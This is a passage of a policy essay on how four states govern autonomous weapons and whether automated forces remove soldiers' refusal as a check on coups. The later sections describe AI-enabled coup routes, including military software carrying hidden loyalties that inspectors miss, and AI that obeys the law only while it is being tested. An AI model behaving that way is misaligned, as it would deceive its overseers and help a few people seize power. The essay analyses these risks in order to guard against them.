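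The court has been more reluctant to intervene in operations in progress. In 2018 it rejected a challenge to the army's rules for shooting at protesters on the Gaza border, and in March 2025 it unanimously rejected a petition for more aid to enter Gaza. Neither case concerned autonomous weapons, but judges who defer to the army on how soldiers open fire would probably also defer to it on how a drone is set up.

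Israeli military lawyers advise commanders on targets, and their chief, the military advocate general, also decides whether to prosecute soldiers. The war put that office under severe political pressure. In July 2024 a crowd that included members of parliament broke into a base to protest against the detention of reservists suspected of abusing a Palestinian prisoner. The advocate general, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, later admitted authorising the leak of a video of the alleged abuse. She resigned in October 2025, and police arrested her days later. She had broken the rules, but her successors also saw that an unpopular prosecution could provoke a political backlash.

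Parliament has less influence. Ministers decide whether to go to war and then notify a Knesset committee, which hears about operations behind closed doors. The Knesset votes on the defence budget, much of which is secret.

Besides the Harpy, Israel has Iron Dome, a rocket defense system that can react faster than its crew. In 2021 Israeli forces reportedly used the first drone swarm in combat, over Gaza, but outsiders did not learn to what extent the drones chose their own targets. In the war that began in 2023, the best-documented use of AI was software that recommended targets to people.

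One technical reason may be that Hamas could not jam Israeli drones on anything like the scale seen in Ukraine, so operators could usually watch a target until impact. Even so, in April 2024 Israeli drone crews killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen whom they mistook for gunmen. The army published its findings and dismissed two officers within days, under heavy pressure from the United States and other allies whose citizens had died. The quick reaction shows that a democracy can punish errors in wartime, though foreign governments may have contributed more to it than Israeli institutions did.

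### What Ukraine automates, and who supervises it

Ukrainian forces depend on drones more than any army before them. Drones carry out more than 95% of their strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the country's drone programme as digital minister and later became defence minister. He told a conference that Ukraine has over 700 drone manufacturers (Tech.eu, *Make robots fight instead of people*, 2026).

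The most common form of autonomy steers the drone on its final approach. The pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle, marks it on the video and presses a button. The software then follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if jamming blanks the pilot's screen. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A unit therefore needs one or two drones to destroy a target instead of five to ten.

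Such a drone is only semi-autonomous. But if it loses its link 500 metres from the target while flying at 100 km an hour, nobody can call it off in the last 18 seconds, even if a car pulls up beside the target.

In 2023, more than a year before the first reports of the V2U, the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had attacked Russian forces without human oversight on a small scale. Saker was selling the drone, so its claim also needs independent confirmation.

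Ukraine has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09. Officials have said that a person makes the final decision to strike, but Fedorov told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". The government has also kept defence out of its plans to regulate AI. Ukraine belongs to Additional Protocol I, so it must carry out weapons reviews. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reported that in November 2026 Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons. Ukraine may expect to gain more from limits on Russia's drones than it loses from limits on its own, or it may doubt that any such protocol will restrain it soon.

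Ukraine's parliament continues to work under martial law, which it has to renew every 90 days, and it appoints and dismisses defence ministers. But the country cannot hold national elections while martial law lasts, the president's party has held most seats since 2019, and much information about weapons is secret.

Ukraine's public still has some influence. In July 2025, parliament voted to end the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, but demonstrators made it reverse the decision nine days later. Thousands protested again after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov as defence minister in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. They wanted him back. In a country under attack, the public may push for more military technology rather than more rules for it.

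### The "Army of Robots"

On September 26, 2026, Fedorov announced the Army of Robots, a private venture that is not part of the armed forces. He plans to invest in arms companies, start new ones and test their machines with army units. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, is the lead investor in Fedorov's investment firm. The Indian Express reports that Fedorov did not identify the organisation behind the Army of Robots.

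He set a deadline of six months for a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier and 12 months for robots to make the first successful assault without infantry. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* describes more modest early tasks, such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or placing a sensor. It also reports that the humanoids are supposed to work autonomously alongside drones and ground vehicles, which would exchange information through algorithms.

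None of this shows who would approve a shot, since a robot can walk to a trench by itself and still wait for a person's permission to fire. According to the promotional video, which is AI-generated, people control the systems from a safe distance. That description also fits the armed ground robots that Ukrainian units began to field in 2024. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) shows one with a stabilised machine gun that an operator aims from a dugout with a tablet, sometimes hundreds of metres away. But a target of one kill within six months gives engineers a reason to reduce human control if the radio link to a humanoid proves unreliable.

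The venture also makes oversight harder. Ukraine's parliament can question a minister about a weapons programme but has no similar power over a former minister's investors. The state still has power as a customer, because a private company cannot lawfully send a robot into battle without the armed forces. Officials currently have less control over how soldiers use the venture's products than the venture has over what it develops. If the defence ministry adopted a written standard for human approval, it could make compliance a condition of every purchase.

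### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

China and the United States may have agreed on a limit on military AI. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as adding that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

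The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) had already reported Xi urging the same thing in Washington in September.

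VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump spoke of future action, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The agreement Bessent described did not include Russia, although Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi that day for a declaration on nuclear risks and other matters. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would force countries to comply even with that declaration.

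In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a much narrower statement affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. They also called for careful and responsible development of military AI. The White House published the statement and the Chinese government repeated it in its own summary, so each could hold the other to the same words.

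| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people must decide | Whether to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" operations, in Bessent's two versions |
| American source | A White House statement | A television interview with the treasury secretary |
| Chinese source | An official summary with the same point | An official summary about human control of AI in general |
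| Way of checking compliance | None | None |

A nuclear launch is also a single decision that a few people can make. Bessent's subject is far larger. Under one version of his rule, people must take part in any decision that software would otherwise make, so someone would have to choose each vehicle that the loitering munition attacks, and ships could not use the automatic mode of a Phalanx gun. The other version covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general could order an offensive and release 500 unsupervised munitions without breaking it.

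Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, also questions whether approval of a whole operation would be enough. The governments would also have to define a "major" action, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September that the two governments would create a channel for AI safety, where they could discuss these issues.

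The looser version would change almost nothing, because all four governments in this comparison, and the United States, already have people decide when to start an offensive. It could still help somewhat in a crisis if it stopped either side from connecting a warning system directly to its missiles. Liao welcomed the understanding but warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

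### Type of government or pressure of war

The two kinds of government do not line up neatly with more and less supervision.

| | Stated policy | Weapons review | Most autonomous use reported in war | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Ban only weapons with all five features; people can suspend the rest | Treaty duty | None | – |
| **Russia** | Human control in a form that each state chooses | Treaty duty | V2U searches for and attacks targets | Its enemy |
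| **Israel** | Human judgment across a weapon's life; existing law is enough | Own policy | Drone swarm over Gaza, with an unknown degree of autonomy | Press reports |
| **Ukraine** | A person makes the final decision | Treaty duty | Scout attacks without oversight | Its manufacturer |

Russia and Ukraine provide the most useful comparison. Russia has an authoritarian president and no independent parliament, while Ukraine has competing parties and citizens who have forced their government to back down. Yet both have put automatic guidance on cheap drones, and each has at least one type of drone that reportedly attacks without an operator. The best explanation seems to be that they face the same jamming on the same front.

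Russia and Ukraine also learn from each other. Fedorov complains that Russia quickly copies and mass-produces new military technology, so when one side decides to automate, the other soon does too. The two countries are therefore not fully independent cases, but they still suggest that competition in war can outweigh differences in government.

Being at war doesn't fully explain why a country builds drones that can attack after losing contact. Israel fought for two years in Gaza without apparently needing them. Its commanders had working radio links and a long list of possible targets, and they automated the search for targets. Armies seem to use automation to get around whatever slows them down most, which was losing contact with drones in Ukraine and finding targets in Gaza. China has faced neither problem in battle, so its restraint has not yet been tested in practice.

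Ukraine might have automated its weapons faster without democratic checks. But it also has reasons for caution that do not depend on democracy, since its drones often fly over its own towns and it needs the goodwill of Western governments. Four countries are too few to separate these influences with confidence.

Government type appears to matter more after an attack. Israeli judges have set conditions for killing suspects, Israeli officers lost their posts over the killing of aid workers, and Ukrainians can protest against a minister's dismissal. Russians risk prison for describing what their army does. None of these Israeli or Ukrainian checks requires a person to approve a drone's target, but they give people more reason to fear the consequences of misusing a weapon. The attacks around Kherson show why this matters even when people fully supervise the weapons. Israel's long war in Gaza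 shows that courts and elections do not guarantee restraint either.

Secrecy distorts comparisons between the four countries. Ukrainian and Israeli companies need customers and investors, so they may exaggerate how much their weapons can do without a human operator. Most reports about Russian drones come from Ukraine. The Chinese army can keep a failed test quiet, whereas an Israeli or Ukrainian newspaper might eventually report one. Israel and Ukraine could therefore look more reckless because outsiders know more about them.

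A drone's settings and the record of its last flight would show whether a person selected the target. None of the four governments publishes this information. Without it, investigators can establish that Russia and Ukraine have both built drones that need very little input from an operator, but not how often either army has let them attack without one.

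## Whether replacing soldiers removes a check on the government

A government can use its army against its own citizens as well as foreign enemies. Soldiers who refuse to attack their fellow citizens are one of the last checks on a government, and machines might not refuse.

### How automation could help a small group seize power

A leader who wants to seize power illegally, or to keep it after losing an election, needs many people to surround the parliament, arrest opponents and perhaps fire on crowds. Some will refuse because the orders are illegal or because they do not want to shoot their neighbours, and a leader who expects many refusals may never give the orders. Autonomous weapons would carry out the same orders unless someone designed them not to, so a few people could do what once took thousands.

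A small group is also easier to fill with people who will obey. If one soldier in ten would refuse to attack a parliament, a leader who needs 1,000 soldiers must expect about a hundred refusals, and each may encourage others. But if launching a drone swarm takes only ten people, the leader can search the whole army for ten who will agree.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, set out the argument in detail with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he also discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over:

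- **Open loyalty.** A head of state has military AI built to obey him personally, with no exception for illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who develops the software hides instructions in it to serve a particular person, and inspectors miss them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

They add that a plotter may not need to control most of the armed forces. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the other units did not intervene.

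Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies the argument to both dictatorships and democracies in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, he writes, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. In democracies, he fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people running a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today (2026) reports that in March he contrasted soldiers, who can question an unlawful command, with huge drone armies controlled by one person. He does not want democracies to give up autonomous weapons, which he thinks have helped Ukraine and would probably help Taiwan.

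His scenario involves millions or even billions of armed drones directed by an AI far more capable than any general. No country has such a force. The loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles could destroy a minister's car, but it could not arrest the minister or hold a building. Still, a coup can sometimes succeed by keeping members of parliament away for a night, and fifty armed drones circling the building might be enough to do that.

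### When soldiers refuse and when they obey

History partly supports the idea that soldiers can check a government by withdrawing their support. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones, and they did much better when members of the security forces changed sides. The defections may not have caused the success, because soldiers also abandon governments that already seem to be losing.

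Whether an army defects depends heavily on how the ruler has built it. Eva Bellin found that in the Arab uprisings of 2011, armies with their own rules and career paths were more willing to let a president fall than armies tied to him by family, sect or patronage. Tunisia's army, for example, did not save President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. In Syria, many conscripts deserted, but the best-equipped units, whose officers came from Bashar al-Assad's own Alawite minority, kept fighting for him. Because rulers like Assad had already found ways to avoid refusals without machines, automation would remove more of a check in a democracy with a professional army than in a dictatorship that picks its soldiers for loyalty.

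South Korea had a recent case of refusal. Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not passed the order on. A colonel in the capital's defence command testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. By about 1 a.m., 190 legislators had got inside, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

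Much of this resistance was delay, which is harder to punish than open disobedience and hard to program into a machine. If Yoon had commanded a working swarm of armed drones and ten willing operators, the legislators might not have reached the chamber in time.

In 1989, the Chinese government's need for soldiers delayed its crackdown on protesters in Beijing by two weeks but did not prevent it, because the Communist Party could replace a general who refused. When the government first sent troops into the city on May 20, residents blocked the roads and argued with the soldiers, who did not force their way through. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a military court sent him to prison. Other officers led the same army into Beijing on the night of June 3. The troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

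### Technicians, obedient soldiers and lawful machines

An automated force still needs people to charge batteries, load warheads, repair engines and update software, and any of them could refuse. This is a good objection to the idea that one person could hold down a country for years. It is a weaker objection to the idea that one person could carry out a coup, because technicians who stop work cannot recall drones that crews have already armed. Technicians preparing drones in a hangar also may not know the target, whereas a soldier outside a parliament can see the legislators.

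Commanders also remain, but the government has fewer people to persuade. If the software had hidden loyalties, the commanders' consent would matter even less, because the software could ignore the officers who think they control it.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders affects what rulers attempt, even though soldiers often obey. They obeyed in Beijing in 1989 and in the Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, and some critics conclude that the check is hardly worth saving. But a president who thinks there is a one in three chance that the army will refuse risks prison if he gives the order. If autonomous weapons removed that risk, he might try something he would otherwise have avoided.

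Armies are also a danger to governments. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts by soldiers and other insiders between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Drones have no ambitions or grievances, so replacing officers with them might protect an elected government from its own army. That protection depends on who can command the drones. If control passes from a thousand officers to a few officials and engineers, fewer people might plot a coup, but each of them could do much more alone.

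One objection is that machines could obey the law more strictly than people do. A soldier may be frightened, loyal to a friend or unsure of the law, while a well-designed system would apply the same rule every time. But some people in an army of 100,000 will object to almost any outrageous order, whereas 100,000 drones with the same software will either all refuse or all obey. Someone who alters that software can change how they all respond at once.

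### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when their users order otherwise. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law when that helps the user. Under the proposal, agents would have legal duties without being legal persons with rights of their own. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them state power.

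LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* repeats an earlier definition of an "agent" as software that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. This definition fits munitions much less well than it fits systems that plan and direct attacks. A loitering munition's image-recognition software can tell a tank from a lorry but cannot interpret a constitution, while the software that decides where to send a thousand munitions might be able to recognise that their target is a parliament. Amodei likewise thinks it especially important that accountability rules cover systems that coordinate or direct weapons.

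Even a capable system would struggle to tell which orders are lawful when the law is in dispute. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament. The Constitutional Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and the parliament named the vice-president acting president. The army hesitated, then shelled the parliament building on Yeltsin's orders. A machine built to obey lawful authority would have had to choose between two men who claimed to be president. Many coups also begin with a decree that looks legal, such as the declaration of martial law in South Korea.

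A system may also obey the law only while it is being tested. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this performative compliance and argues that one-off tests before deployment cannot rule it out, so someone must keep monitoring the system afterwards. Monitoring helps less with rare events, because a military AI might handle ten million routine orders lawfully before anyone asks it to help with a coup.

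The biggest weakness of programming weapons to refuse certain orders is that whoever controls the software can order a version that doesn't refuse. The check would then depend on engineers objecting, as it now depends on soldiers. AI companies' staff have protested against military contracts before, so engineers might object, but a government needs far fewer engineers than soldiers and can choose them carefully.

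Commanders also object, because they need weapons that work when ordered to, which was the appeals court's concern in the Anthropic case. The law for soldiers offers a possible compromise. American troops must obey lawful orders, and courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys takes a personal risk. But obeying is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was illegal. Designers could build weapons to the same standard, so that they would refuse to attack a parliament but would still follow orders in battle when the legality of a target was unclear.

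They could also make the standard stricter at home than abroad. A false refusal in the Taiwan Strait might lose a ship, while one in Ohio would usually mean only that an officer had to find people to do the job. This would considerably reduce the conflict with commanders, but an enemy could stop a weapon from firing, or a plotter could get it to fire, by feeding it a false location.

Political leaders do not always welcome human soldiers refusing orders. In November 2025, Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly and four House Democrats told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders, which military law already allows. President Trump called the video seditious, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later censured Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Officials who react this way are unlikely to buy drones designed to refuse illegal orders.

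### Off switches, logs and bans

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests giving courts or a legal review panel an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons. The president could then launch a drone army but could not keep it going against a judge's order. Davidson and his co-authors also want to prevent anyone from controlling military AI alone.

Two officers in an American launch centre must act together to fire a nuclear missile, but the president alone can give the order. A switch that let a judge turn off drones would check a leader's power to order attacks with them. But the switch would need a radio link, which jamming can cut, and an enemy who stole the codes could switch off an army in the middle of a war. Judges also need time to hear a case. A switch that worked only on weapons inside the country would avoid most of these problems, because foreign jamming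 is less likely there and attacks are seldom urgent.

Logs open to legislators would record who gave each order, and an officer who expects a hearing may hesitate to give an illegal one. But legislators can read a log only if they can still meet, and in Seoul the outcome depended on a few hours. Whenever the military arms a large number of autonomous weapons at home, an automatic alert to both parties' leaders would be more useful than a log they receive later. The alert would have to come from equipment that the executive could not quietly disconnect.

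Amodei's simplest proposal is to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by police. He sees a case for using them against foreign adversaries such as Russia, but none for using them against Americans. Police are a concern because a city that already owns armed robots can more easily automate them. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after public protest.

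A ban on autonomous force against people and occupied vehicles or buildings would make more sense than a complete ban, because bases and airports may need automatic guns or jammers against drone attacks. It would give officers, engineers and judges a clear rule to cite, so they would not have to argue about whether human judgment had been "appropriate". Someone would still have to be willing to enforce it against a president who broke it.

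### What American law says about troops at home

The main limit on using the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion, or when he considers that unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. George H. W. Bush used it during the Los Angeles riots of 1992.

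Courts can enforce some of these limits. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued. The majority found that the government had not identified any law allowing the military to enforce the laws there. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern the Insurrection Act, which Trump had not invoked.

The Posse Comitatus Act does not mention autonomous weapons, but it applies to anyone who uses "any part" of the armed forces to enforce the law. Sending Army drones to break up a protest would therefore probably violate it, just as sending a platoon would. However, prosecutors belong to the executive branch and have hardly ever brought a case under the act. In practice, the act has relied partly on officers who know the rule and object to orders that would break it, and automation would replace those officers.

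Of the 2026 bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Slotkin introduced on March 17, comes closest to extending these limits. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". If "target" includes aiming weapons, a drone system could not target everyone at a demonstration unless the department had a legal basis for each person. The secretary could not waive this rule.

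The bill still would not ban autonomous weapons at home. It would not amend the Posse Comitatus Act or bind the police, and the department could argue that suspicion of a crime was enough to target someone. Its separate rule on lethal force requires appropriate human judgment and supervision everywhere, but the secretary could waive that rule for a year at a time. To do so, he would have to certify that the weapon departs from its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. This is a sensible test of accuracy in war, but in a coup, a drone that carried out an illegal order perfectly would pass, and a drone's refusal to carry it out would count as an error.

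Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Senator Adam Schiff was also writing safeguards for warfare and surveillance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans or deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, considers it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

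Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the Senate committee's draft of the defence authorization act to include her text, and took this as a sign that both parties saw a need for limits. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. Her text would require the secretary to notify Congress within five days of waiving the rule on lethal force. That is much better than the 30 days now allowed for waivers of the Pentagon's own policy, but it is still far longer than the roughly six hours that martial law lasted in South Korea.
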